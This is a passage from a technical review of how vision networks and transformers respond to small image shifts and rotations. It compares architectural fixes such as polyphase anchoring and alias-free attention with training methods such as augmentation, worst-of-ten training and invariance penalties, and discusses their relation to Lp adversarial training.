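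Gunasekar also suggested that with extremely large datasets, robustness "might naturally come from dataset size itself rather than model priors". Shifman and Weiss quote this and offer OpenCLIP as evidence against it. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion pictures, yet a one-pixel shift changed the nearest neighbour for 43% of the test pictures. Scale may still help, since OpenCLIP's representation is 20 points more stable than the plain ViT's, but the two models also differ in ways other than the number of training pictures.

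Patch size has a clearer effect. Bhojanapalli and colleagues expected large patches to make ViTs more sensitive to shifts smaller than a patch. In their grid search over rotations and shifts, ViTs with 16-pixel patches did about as well as ResNets of comparable size, while ViTs with 32-pixel patches did much worse. This is probably because a ViT with 32-pixel patches reduces the resolution 32-fold in a single step, whereas a ResNet does so in five steps with many layers between them.

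### Choosing the patch grid from the content

Adaptive polyphase sampling, which chooses a sampling grid based on its content, also works for patches. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* calls its version polyphase anchoring. A grid with 16-pixel spacing has 256 possible starting points, and the method picks the one whose pixels have the largest norm. It then shifts the image cyclically so that those pixels become the top left corners of the patches, and the ViT cuts the image into patches as usual.

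For example, the row 5 1 0 0 2 0 0 1 splits into two patches of four pixels, (5 1 0 0) and (2 0 0 1). Among the pairs of pixels four apart, 5 and 2 have the largest norm, and they already start the two patches. A circular shift by one pixel gives 1 5 1 0 0 2 0 0, which an ordinary ViT would cut into (1 5 1 0) and (0 2 0 0). Anchoring moves the 5 and the 2 back to the start of their patches, which recovers the original two patches.

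Several newer transformers save computation by applying attention only within small windows of neighbouring tokens. These windows form another fixed grid, which anchoring handles in the same way. The paper replaces ordinary position codes with a small, cyclically padded convolution, which gives each token information about its neighbours without encoding its absolute position.

Each network was trained from scratch on ImageNet with and without these changes. The small ViT's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.4% and its consistency from 86.6% to 100%. The accuracy of Twins, a transformer with windows, stayed at about 80.6%, but its consistency rose from 91.3% to 100%. Under an attack with shifts of a few pixels, the original Twins' accuracy fell to 62.4%, while the modified version gave each image the same label under every shift.

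Rojas-Gomez and colleagues made similar changes to four transformers. They computed the tokens for every grid before choosing one, and also adapted the layers that merge neighbouring tokens. On CIFAR-10, the full set of changes raised the consistency of Swin-T, one of the four, from 83.3% to 100%. When they left out any one of the adaptive patches, windows or merging, it was 94.6% to 96.3%.

Their ImageNet results show how much of the benefit remains under crop shifts. Each figure measures how often the classifier predicts the same class for two randomly shifted copies of an image.

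| Network | Cyclic, original | Cyclic, adaptive | Crop, original | Crop, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 86.7 | 99.98 | 92.4 | 93.2 |
| SwinV2-T | 87.7 | 99.98 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| CvT-13 | 86.9 | 100 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MViTv2-T | 90.0 | 100 | 93.9 | 94.1 |

The gain is 10 to 13 points for cyclic shifts but less than one point for crop shifts. A likely reason is that the layer chooses one grid for the whole image, so when the new strip at the edge changes which grid has the largest norm, every patch changes. The adaptive networks also process 10% to 20% fewer images per second, so the method doesn't seem worth the slowdown for ordinary camera movement.

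### Attention that moves with the picture

Michaeli and Soudry aim for invariance to fractional shifts, which requires a different kind of attention. They start from XCiT, a transformer that uses cross-covariance attention:

$$\text{XCA}(X)=V\,\text{softmax}\left(\hat K^\top\hat Q/\tau\right)$$

The hats mean that each column is scaled to length 1, and τ is a learned number. The important change is the order of multiplication, because QKᵀ has one entry for each pair of tokens, whereas KᵀQ has one for each pair of channels. A channel is one column of X, which holds one value for each token.

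The proof that this layer is equivariant has three steps:

1. Each column of Q, K and V is a fixed weighted sum of the channels of X. If all the channels shift by some distance Δ, whole or fractional, so do these columns.
2. An entry of KᵀQ multiplies a column of K by a column of Q, place by place, and adds up the results. By Parseval's theorem, the same sum can run over the frequencies ω of the two columns instead. A shift multiplies both by the same phase, and the two phases cancel:

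$$\hat k_i(\omega)e^{i\omega\Delta}\;\overline{\hat q_j(\omega)e^{i\omega\Delta}}=\hat k_i(\omega)\,\overline{\hat q_j(\omega)}$$

3. KᵀQ therefore doesn't change when the picture shifts, and neither does its softmax. The output is a weighted sum of the columns of V, which move with the picture, with weights that stay the same. So the output moves with the picture too.

(In step 2, the hats stand for the Fourier transform of a column, not for scaling.)

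Softmax does no harm here because a shift doesn't change its inputs. But the layer also lacks the direct comparison between positions that distinguishes a plain ViT. It mixes each token's own channels, using the same weights everywhere in the image. Neighbouring tokens exchange details only through the convolutions that XCiT adds to every block, which make it a hybrid of a vision transformer and a convolutional network.

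The rest of the Alias-Free ViT follows the alias-free convolutional network. Filtering the image enough to prevent aliasing at a single stride of 16 would remove most of its detail, so the model replaces the patch step with several small strided convolutions, each with its own filter. It applies activation functions on a finer grid, and its layer normalisation divides all tokens by one common number. It also drops positional encodings, which raised accuracy on the smaller XCiT-Nano from 70.4% to 70.7%.

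The table compares three versions of XCiT-Small on ImageNet under cyclic shifts. The attacker uses the same two grids of 169 shifts as in the earlier XCiT results, one in whole-pixel steps and one in half-pixel steps.

| | Original | Adaptive sampling | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.0 | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| Worst-case accuracy, whole pixels | 70.9 | 81.3 | 81.3 |
| Worst-case accuracy, half pixels | 71.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |
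| Training time (hours on eight GPUs) | 69 | 98 | 487 |

The alias-free version loses half a point under the whole-pixel attack, compared with 11 points for the original. Adaptive sampling does equally well on that test with a fifth of the training time. However, the half-pixel result overstates adaptive sampling's robustness. Its output is the same for any two shifts that differ by whole pixels, so the 169 half-pixel shifts produce only four different outputs. A finer grid would give the attacker more distinct outputs to choose from.

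The alias-free version takes seven times as long to train as the original, mainly because of the Fourier transforms that change the resolution. Its invariance is also inexact because it keeps the usual activation function, GELU, so the 99% consistency that Michaeli and Soudry measured is not guaranteed. They kept GELU because polynomials lowered the accuracy of XCiT-Nano from 70.4% to 65.8%.

When Michaeli and Soudry trained XCiT-Small from scratch on small datasets, the alias-free version was less accurate than the original, although one might expect built-in invariance to help most when training data is scarce. It scored 83.4% against 85.3% on CIFAR-100 and 88.5% against 89.6% on photographs of cars. The alias-free version was slightly more accurate when they started from the ImageNet weights.

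They also attacked several transformers with two more realistic kinds of shift, and the alias-free version did best on both. With crop shifts of up to 6 pixels, the plain ViT lost the most accuracy, which fits the comparison by Shifman and Weiss, where its representation was unstable. With fractional shifts of up to one pixel, made by bilinear interpolation, it did better than the original XCiT, Swin and CvT, which all contain convolutions or other features borrowed from convolutional networks.

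Michaeli and Soudry call this second result surprising. One possible explanation for the result is that a plain ViT's first layer takes a weighted sum over 256 pixels before any activation function, so the slight blur from interpolation may largely average out. The plain ViT was also the largest of these networks, with 86 million weights against 20 to 28 million for the others. Whatever the cause, the result shows that convolutional features don't improve robustness to every kind of small movement.

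### Small rotations

The grid search of Bhojanapalli and colleagues is still the most direct comparison of the two families under small rotations, but it combines rotations with shifts. Much of a ViT's difficulty with small angles probably comes from its sensitivity to shifts. A 2-degree rotation moves the corners of a 16-pixel patch by less than 0.4 pixels relative to its center, so for the first layer it is almost the same as a different shift in each patch, as it is in a convolutional network.

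The remedies for shifts don't carry over directly to rotations, which move patches by different amounts. Adaptive sampling chooses one grid for the whole image, so it can't match all the patches. The phases in the proof for cross-covariance attention cancel only if every part of the image moves by the same distance.

*Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) examines whether a small rotation causes only a small change in the position codes, which is a weaker requirement than invariance. Stable codes can't ensure a stable label, because the rotation also changes the contents of every patch. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) instead adds a module to the ViT that handles the change in geometry separately from the classification.

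Recent tests of vision-language models mostly use much larger angles. In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on how objects in a picture relate to each other, before and after rotating the picture 90° clockwise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three benchmarks of such questions.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
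|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot (yes/no), upright | 76.6 | 75.4 | 72.3 |
| Reefknot (yes/no), turned | 73.0 | 71.7 | 65.2 |
| R-Bench, upright | 80.2 | 76.0 | 79.7 |
| R-Bench, turned | 78.5 | 48.9 | 72.7 |
| MMRel, upright | 89.8 | 90.9 | 64.0 |
| MMRel, turned | 58.8 | 53.3 | 30.5 |

All three models lost accuracy on every benchmark, but not all of these losses count as errors in the sense of a rotation attack. A quarter turn changes "above" into "to the right of", so a model can describe the turned picture correctly and still be marked wrong. Shin and colleagues reply that people mentally turn such a picture upright before answering. This is reasonable for a photograph that is obviously sideways, but it means the benchmarks test whether a model follows that convention as well as whether it recognizes the objects. On MMRel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30.5%, well below the 50% that guessing would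 give on yes/no questions, which suggests that some of its answers were marked wrong for this reason.

Telling GPT-5.1 in the prompt that the picture was rotated barely helped. Turning the picture upright first, with a small separate program that detects its orientation, worked much better. On Reefknot's multiple-choice questions about actions, GPT-5.1 then scored 95.0%, compared with 95.4% on the original pictures.

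The losses and this remedy have little bearing on small angles. A quarter turn maps the grid of 16-pixel patches exactly onto itself, while a 3-degree turn needs interpolation and leaves empty corners. A program that recognises quarter turns would not correct a 3-degree tilt. The mild resampling distortions that lowered scores in *VLM-RobustBench* are closer to the effect of a small rotation.

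## Training on rotated and shifted images

Training on rotated and shifted copies of images, with the correct labels, can also teach a network of any architecture to ignore small movements. How well this works depends on how the trainer chooses the copies and how closely the test images resemble the training images.

### Random augmentation

The simplest method, random augmentation, draws a new angle and two new shifts each time a picture comes up in training, with every value in the attack range S equally likely. Training then looks for the weights W that give the lowest average loss:

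$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim S}\left[\mathcal{L}(W,T(x,t),y)\right]$$

T(x, t) is image x after transformation t, and y is its correct label. The method adds little computation because the network still processes one copy of each image at a time.

Engstrom and colleagues trained networks this way on the usual attack range (30 degrees and about 10% of the image size) and on a wider one (40 degrees and about 13%). They tested all the networks with the same grid search over the usual range. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

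| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, grid | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.3 | 26.0 | 92.6 | 2.8 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| Random, usual range | 99.5 | 95.8 | 90.0 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 32.9 |
| Random, wider range | 99.3 | 97.0 | 88.8 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 33.9 |

Random augmentation nearly solves the problem on MNIST, helps a lot on CIFAR-10 and does almost nothing on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result seems reliable, since Yang and colleagues averaged 58.3% over five training runs with a different ResNet.

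Even on CIFAR-10, the augmented network labels 90.9% of the pictures correctly after one random transformation, 32 points more than under the worst transformations found by grid search. Training minimizes the average loss over random transformations, which helps to explain this gap. Suppose a network misclassifies every picture under 1% of the transformations. Its accuracy on random transformations is 99%, so its average loss can be very low, but its grid accuracy is zero because about 8 of the 775 grid points cause an error on each picture.

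Training on the wider range raised grid accuracy by 1 to 3 points on all three datasets. This is probably because a network trained only up to 30 degrees gets no examples beyond that limit, so it learns less about images near 30 degrees than about images in the middle of the range.

Augmentation also reduced accuracy on unmodified pictures, by 2.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 10 points on ImageNet. Both augmented networks were more accurate on randomly transformed pictures than on unmodified ones (90.9% against 90.0% on CIFAR-10, and 68.6% against 66.0% on ImageNet), probably because they rarely saw upright pictures during training. An angle drawn at random from the ±30-degree range has only a 1 in 30 chance of falling within one degree of upright.

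### Why ImageNet is different

Engstrom and colleagues don't explain the ImageNet exception, but their other results rule out some explanations. The table shows four ResNet-50s, and the one in the last row was trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each picture.

| Training | Clean | One random transformation | Grid, both | Grid, shifts only | Grid, rotations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
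| Standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 | 45.0 |
| Standard, without random crops | 70.8 | 59.1 | 16.5 | 45.2 | 34.2 |
| Random augmentation | 66.0 | 68.6 | 32.9 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| Worst of ten | 76.1 | 73.2 | 52.8 | 61.2 | 61.1 |

Random augmentation improved the network's accuracy on average and slightly improved it against rotations, but accuracy against shifts fell by 15 points, even though the network had trained on shifted images. Its accuracy under shifts alone was almost the same as that of the network trained without random crops.

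Standard ImageNet training already cuts a random window out of each photograph, which is a form of shift augmentation, and leaving this out halves grid accuracy. This may partly explain why adding random rotations and shifts helped less on ImageNet. If they replaced the crops instead of adding to them, the network would have lost the benefit of the crops, but the paper's description of the training is unclear on this point. The crops can't fully explain the smaller gain, because CIFAR-10 training also uses random crops and augmentation still raised grid accuracy there by 56 points.

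The worst-of-ten network in the last row trained on the same attack range without losing clean accuracy, so the range itself doesn't explain the 10-point drop. On CIFAR-10, training on the hardest of ten random copies instead of a single one improved clean accuracy by only 1.3 points. A 10-point difference on ImageNet is surprising, and somebody should repeat the experiment before treating 33% as the limit for random augmentation there. The border also affects accuracy. When Engstrom and colleagues put the photographs on a larger black canvas, random augmentation raised ImageNet grid accuracy from 15.4% to 28.5%.

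Another possible explanation is that ImageNet pictures are more varied. One handwritten 7 looks much like another, so what a network learns about rotated training digits should carry over to the test digits, whereas photographs of dogs differ much more. Comparing grid accuracy on training and test pictures would show how much this matters, but Engstrom and colleagues report it only for test pictures.

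### Photographer's bias

Azulay and Weiss also asked why networks trained on random crops are still sensitive to one-pixel shifts, even though such a network is as likely to see a photograph as a copy of it shifted by one pixel. They answer that the training loss only encourages invariance on the training pictures, so a network can bring that loss to zero while remaining sensitive to shifts of other kinds of pictures.

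This matters because the training pictures don't show objects at all positions and sizes. Photographers centre their subjects and fill the frame with them. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes by hand in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, then plotted their positions and the distance between them, which indicates how large the dog appears. Nearly all the pictures were centred close-ups of the dog's face. Azulay and Weiss also ran a statistical test on all the ImageNet categories and concluded that the dataset is extremely biased in the sizes and positions of its objects. Random crops move the terrier a little, but they rarely turn a close-up into a picture of a small dog in a corner.

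If this explanation is right, networks should be more stable on pictures that resemble their training data. To test this, Azulay and Weiss gave each of 1,000 ImageNet validation pictures a typicality score:

1. Run the picture through ResNet-50 and take the list of features from its second-to-last layer.
2. Find the 10 training pictures whose features correlate most strongly with that list.
3. Average the 10 correlations.

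A close-up of a dog's face scores high for typicality, and the same dog photographed from a distance among other objects scores low. When Azulay and Weiss moved the crop window by one pixel, the chance that the predicted label changed was close to zero for the most typical pictures and almost 30% for the least typical. The results were similar for three different networks, all trained on the same biased dataset.

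One objection is that unusual pictures are also harder to classify, and almost any small change can alter the label of a picture that the network classifies with low confidence. Azulay and Weiss partly checked this by testing whether one network's confidence predicted how stable the other networks were. It did, but apparently less well than typicality. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because the typicality score comes from a trained network and may reflect how easily that network classifies the picture.

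Azulay and Weiss's CIFAR-10 experiment is more direct, because it changes the training. They trained three ResNet-50s: one without augmentation, one on pictures shrunk and placed at random positions on a black background, and one on pictures enlarged and then cropped. They then measured how often a one-pixel shift changed each network's label for pictures of different sizes. Augmentation helped mainly within the range of sizes used in training. The network trained on shifted small pictures was more stable on small pictures, and the network trained on crops was more stable on enlarged ones. They saw no sign that either network had learned a general rule about shifts.

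Engstrom and colleagues' networks trained with only black or only reflected borders did poorly on the other kind, but a network trained on a random mix did about as well on each kind as the better of the two single-border networks. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, adding mirror images, which are outside the attack range, to the MNIST training data lowered accuracy under the worst of ten rotations and shifts from 27.2% to 14.2%. Mirror images of most digits aren't valid digits, though, so this drop doesn't show that augmentation that keeps digits valid would hurt.

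In Gunasekar's CIFAR-10 experiments, by contrast, a vision transformer trained on shifts of up to 4 pixels kept its average accuracy for shifts of up to 8. This suggests that what a network learns can extend beyond the range it trains on, at least to larger shifts of the same kind.

### Training on the worst of ten

Random augmentation trains for average accuracy, while the attacker looks for the worst case. Robust optimisation instead trains for the worst case directly:

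$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{t\in S}\;\mathcal{L}(W,T(x,t),y)$$

Training now requires finding, for each image, the rotation and shift that give the highest loss. Grid search is too slow for this, so Engstrom and colleagues use worst-of-10 instead. Each time an image comes up, they run the network on ten randomly rotated and shifted copies and update the weights using only the copy with the highest loss.

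Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each picture takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, instead of one of each. If both kinds of pass take equally long, that is 11 passes instead of 2, and Engstrom and colleagues say training takes roughly six times as long. Ten tries will often miss the worst possible transformation, but each picture gets ten new ones every time it is used in training.

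Worst-of-ten training raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 69.2% with the usual range and 71.2% with the wider one, compared with 58.9% and 61.7% for random augmentation. On MNIST it reached 97.3% and 97.9%. On ImageNet it reached 52.8% with the usual range, 20 percentage points more than random augmentation, and 50.2% with the wider one. Clean accuracy stayed level with the standard network's on ImageNet and fell by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10.

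The ImageNet gain came almost entirely from rotations. Accuracy under rotations alone rose from 45.0% with standard training to 61.1%, while accuracy under shifts alone rose only from 60.4% to 61.2%. The network had perhaps already learned most of what it could about shifts from random crops, and it still had the strides that make it sensitive to them. It still failed on about a third of the images it had classified correctly without any transformation.

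Engstrom and colleagues conjecture that a better search for the worst transformation would improve the results further, but other experiments suggest that the gains shrink quickly. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a penalty for inconsistent predictions. Grid accuracy rose from 73.4% with one random try per picture to 77.3% with ten, but only to 77.5% with twenty. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* replaced the random tries with its evolution strategy, which stores the worst transformation found so far for each training picture and continues the search from there. On MNIST, grid accuracy was 87.2% after training on ten random tries. With the evolution strategy, it was 86.2% with ten tries, 87.1% with twenty and 90.1% with fifty, but training with fifty tries took about five times as long as with ten.

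Ten tries cover much less of the attack range when the attack has more parameters. The same project also trained MNIST networks on six parameters, adding shear and separate changes of width and height. After worst-of-ten training, accuracy was 75.9% against ten random tries but 39.6% against a hundred. The evolution strategy did about as well in two of its three runs and much worse in the third.

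The trainer can also give up some robustness to gain clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared training on only the worst copy of each image with training on both that copy and the original. On CIFAR-10, including the original raised clean accuracy from 91.8% to 93.4% and lowered grid accuracy from 71.2% to 68.1%. A network with standard training had 92.1% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, including the original raised clean accuracy from 68.8% to 73.0% and lowered grid accuracy from 38.2% to 35.9%. Including the original may well be the better choice for ordinary use.

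Worst-case training works for any transformation that a program can apply to an image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) generalizes this as model-based robust training. When the transformation is known, this approach uses it to generate worst-case training examples, without changing the network's architecture.

### Penalising changed predictions

Worst-of-ten training tells the network the correct label for a transformed copy but doesn't compare its output with the output for the original. Invariance regularisation adds this comparison to the loss as a penalty R, multiplied by a number λ that sets its strength:

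$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)+\lambda R(f,X,Y)\right]$$

Here f(X) is the network's list of class scores for picture X, Y is the correct label and ℓ is the classification loss. Yang and colleagues tested several penalties, including the two below, where G^X is the set of acceptable transformed versions of X:

$$R_{\ell_2}=\sup_{x'\in G^X}\|f(X)-f(x')\|_2^2$$

$$R_{\text{KL}}=\sup_{x'\in G^X}D_{\text{KL}}(f(x'),f(X))$$

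The ℓ₂ penalty is the squared distance between the two lists of scores. The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the network computes from them. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct class a probability of 90% for a picture and 60% for a tilted copy. The network labels both correctly, but the KL penalty is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. It is zero only if the probabilities are equal. A network that gave every picture the same probabilities would have no penalty, so the formula still needs the classification loss.

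Worst-case training is a special case of this formula. If the penalty is the highest loss on any transformed copy minus the loss on the original, and λ is 1, the original's loss cancels, leaving only the worst-case loss.

Yang and colleagues support the method with two theorems. According to the first, if training can choose from a set of functions that includes every invariant function, then all functions with the lowest possible worst-case loss are invariant. Minimising the ordinary loss among invariant functions therefore also minimises the worst-case loss. The proof uses the fact that an attacker can choose among the network's outputs for all versions of a picture, so replacing those outputs with any one of them can't raise the worst-case loss.

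Under the second theorem, if all transformed versions of a picture have the same label, or more generally the same probability of each label, then a function that minimises the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss. In this case, robustness does not reduce clean accuracy. Earlier work had constructed examples in which robustness to small pixel changes must reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues point out that rotations and shifts are different because each picture belongs to exactly one set of transformed versions, whereas the sets of pictures within a given pixel distance of one another overlap.

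The theorems assume unlimited data, perfect training and images that lose no information when rotated or shifted. Real images lose their corners and some sharpness, and the search covers a wider range than the set of acceptable versions. The table shows results for a ResNet-32, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | SVHN, clean | SVHN, grid | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
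| Standard | 95.5 | 18.9 | 92.1 | 9.5 |
| Random augmentation | 94.0 | 82.6 | 89.9 | 58.3 |
| Random augmentation, KL penalty | 96.2 | 90.9 | 89.5 | 73.2 |
| Worst of ten | 96.0 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 71.2 |
| Worst of ten, KL penalty | 96.1 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 77.5 |

The penalty added 15 points of grid accuracy to random augmentation on CIFAR-10, putting it above worst-of-ten training without a penalty. It added 6 points to worst-of-ten training, with little extra computation. The gain for worst-of-ten training was larger on CIFAR-100, where a similar ℓ₂ penalty raised grid accuracy from 38.2% to 49.3%. The method also works without labels for the transformed copies. When Yang and colleagues computed the classification loss on the original pictures alone and used random copies only for the KL penalty, CIFAR-10 grid accuracy was 73.5%.

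The prediction that robustness wouldn't reduce clean accuracy held on SVHN, whose house numbers naturally appear at different angles, but not on CIFAR-10, where the penalised networks were about 2 points less accurate than those given standard training. The theorem doesn't require the data to contain tilted pictures, so the loss must arise because its idealised assumptions don't hold in practice.

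These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose λ using grid accuracy on the test set. But the penalised networks beat the unpenalised ones over a wide range of λ, so that choice can't explain the whole gain. Larger values of λ lowered clean accuracy.

### Training compared with built-in equivariance

Yang and colleagues also tested networks designed to handle rotation. One was a 44-layer group-equivariant ResNet, whose equivariance is guaranteed for quarter turns and mirror images but not for the angles in the attack range. When trained without rotated images, it reached a grid accuracy of only 16.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.5% for the ordinary ResNet-32.

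When both were trained with random rotations, the equivariant network reached 71.6% and the ordinary one 58.3%. The equivariant design therefore seems to help the network learn from rotated images, although this network also has more layers. The ordinary network with random augmentation and a KL penalty did at least as well, at 73.2%. On SVHN, the ordinary network with the penalty did better, at 90.9% against 84.9%.

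The results were similar for spatial transformer networks, which estimate how an image has been transformed and undo the transformation before classifying it. On SVHN, the grid accuracy of such a network rose from 36.7% to 79.3% when its training included rotations. Yang and colleagues didn't combine the specialized architectures with worst-of-ten training or a penalty. Their comparison therefore shows that training can make up for a lack of built-in equivariance, but not whether equivariance would still help a network trained with the best methods.

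Augmentation remains standard in such work. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* calls it "hard to outperform" and trains all the models it compares, including its own, with random shearing, scaling and rotation. The paper says this is necessary because the images in its two datasets vary very little in rotation and scale.

### Matching the evidence as well as the label

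A network can give a rotated picture the right label for the wrong reason, for example by recognising a motorcycle from the road under it. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, a preprint from July, penalise a network for relying on different parts of a picture after a transformation. They start from a trained network and fine-tune it:

1. Divide the picture into 16 regions.
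2. Add regions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a score for how well the selected regions support the prediction.
3. Stop when the selected regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7.
4. Transform the picture and find where the selected regions have moved.
5. Penalise the network if, at any step, some other region of the transformed picture scores higher than the corresponding one, or if the final selection no longer reaches 0.7.

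The penalty applies only if the network classifies the original picture correctly and confidently and the selected regions cover a small enough area. Otherwise the network might learn to rely on bad evidence. Jiao and colleagues apply the penalty only once every 20 training steps, but it still raises the time per pass over ImageNet from 2.6 to 5.4 hours on one processor.

The table gives ImageNet accuracy before and after this fine-tuning. The rotation figures are averaged over six angles (15, 30 and 45 degrees in each direction), and the crop figures are averaged over ten windows cut from a larger version of each photograph.

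| | Clean | Crop | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, before | 80.3 | 72.6 | 67.7 |
| ResNet-50, after | 80.2 | 72.6 | 68.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B, before | 83.8 | 78.1 | 75.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B, after | 83.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 |

Rotation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by nearly 13 points, and the method recovered 0.7 points of that loss. The method made ConvNeXt-B slightly worse under both crops and rotations, and the model's average gain of 0.33 points over four kinds of transformation came from warping and scaling. Jiao and colleagues also say the method makes a ViT-B/16 more robust to all four kinds, but the table they cite contains no results for these transformations.

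These are averages over fixed transformations, so the effect on worst-case accuracy is unknown. The method does make the evidence the network uses more consistent. In a separate test with a ViT-B/16 on 100 ImageNet classes, the overlap between the regions selected before and after a mirror flip rose from 0.14 to 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. The network still relied mostly on different regions in the two images, and the small accuracy gains suggest that consistent evidence contributes little to robustness at this level.

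### Does web-scale data remove the bias?

In Shifman and Weiss's crop-shift tests, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 changed some of their labels under the worst one-pixel shift, despite their very large training sets. If networks are only invariant for pictures like those they trained on, a dataset large enough to contain every kind of picture might still solve the problem.

A larger set of web pictures isn't necessarily less biased, because people who post photographs online also centre their subjects. Billions of pictures must include more small and off-centre objects than ImageNet does, but a network can still get a low average loss by handling the common cases well. The DINOv2 and OpenCLIP results can't separate the effect of dataset size from that of variety, and they cover shifts but not rotations. A better test would train the same network on datasets of increasing size, with and without worst-of-ten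 transformations, and run a grid search over rotations and shifts on each trained network.

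## Whether Lp adversarial training helps

Worst-of-ten training adapts Lp adversarial training, an older defence against pixel noise. Lp adversarial training searches for the worst pixel change within a fixed Lp budget, while worst-of-ten training searches for the worst rotation and shift. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) searches for the pixel change in one step, moving every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, which finds changes that raise the loss more but makes training several times slower.

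### Pixel-trained networks under grid search

Engstrom and colleagues ran their usual grid search on networks trained against L∞ noise. The table gives the percentage of test pictures labelled correctly.

| | MNIST, standard | MNIST, L∞-trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified pictures | 99.3 | 98.7 | 92.6 | 80.2 |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2 | 88.0 | 60.9 | 58.3 |
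| Grid search, shifts only | 89.8 | 34.1 | 66.2 | 59.0 |
| Grid search, rotations only | 71.0 | 72.0 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| Grid search, both | 26.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

On MNIST, Lp adversarial training made the network clearly less robust, mostly to shifts. On CIFAR-10, it raised grid accuracy by 3 points but lowered clean accuracy by 12. The L∞-trained and standard CIFAR-10 networks kept about the same share of their initially correct classifications under shifts alone (74% and 71%) and under rotations alone (26% and 27%).

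Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found much the same on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Grid accuracy was 5.9% after standard training and about 9% after L∞ training. Training on rotations and shifts also failed to protect against L∞ noise, with their network getting every picture wrong at 4/255.

### What the training covers

Lp adversarial training helps so little because its pixel budget covers only tiny shifts of sharp edges. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixel values by about 32 times a budget of 8/255, so the budget covers shifts of only about 0.03 pixels, a hundredth of the 3 pixels that the attacker may use. Training within the budget does not push the network to keep the same label over the rest of the attack range.

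This explains why Lp adversarial training would fail to help, but not why it does harm on MNIST, which Engstrom and colleagues don't explain. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of an L∞-trained MNIST network had learned thresholds. Most pixels in a digit image are black, so noise within the budget can't push them over the threshold. Thresholding removes this noise but doesn't help against movement, because the digit that passes the threshold is still in the wrong place.

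### Combined attacks

An attacker can also add pixel noise to a rotated and shifted picture. Engstrom and colleagues combined PGD with random transformations and with grid search, and found that the losses in accuracy roughly add up. If noise alone lowers accuracy by 20 points and rotating and shifting alone lowers it by 30, the combination lowers it by about 50. This fits the idea that the two attacks exploit separate weaknesses.

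In that test the attacker has the full budget for both noise and movement. Tramèr and Boneh made the attacker split one budget between the two. An attacker who uses half of it on movement may rotate the picture by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels, and add up to half the full amount of noise. They tested networks trained on whichever of the two attacks was more damaging for each picture. Letting the attacker mix the attacks, rather than choose one per picture, lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

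Mixing two kinds of pixel noise, L∞ and L1 (which limits the sum of all the changes), helped the attacker much less, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. For a linear classifier, the damage from pixel noise is proportional to its budget, so a mixture causes a weighted average of the two damages, which can't exceed the larger one. Damage from movement isn't proportional in this way, since a 1.5-pixel shift may move a feature off its detector as completely as a 3-pixel shift. Tramèr and Boneh prove for linear classifiers, on the artificial task described next, that mixing noise with movement is strictly stronger than choosing between them.

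### Three proofs of a trade-off

So far the two kinds of robustness look unrelated. Three groups of researchers have each proved, in a simplified setting, that increasing one can reduce the other.

Tramèr and Boneh use images with one strong pixel and d weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1, the strong pixel has mean y and standard deviation 1/α, and each weak pixel has mean yα/√d and standard deviation 1. With α = 2 and d = 10,000, the sign of the strong pixel alone matches the label 97.7% of the time. Each weak pixel has a mean of only ±0.02, so it predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of the sum of all the weak pixels also matches the label 97.7% of the time.

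Noise of 0.04 per pixel reverses the means of the weak pixels, which ruins a classifier that adds them up, but it barely affects the strong pixel. A shift moves the strong pixel to one of N places among the weak ones, where a classifier can't easily find it because the weak pixels vary even more. The sum doesn't change. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the average error of any classifier over the two attacks is at least

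$$\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

For large N, no classifier does much better than always answering +1, which gives an average error of 1/2. For whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels, N is 49 and 1/√N is 1/7, so the limit could be fairly loose. The proof also requires the weak pixels to be interchangeable, which real pixels are not.

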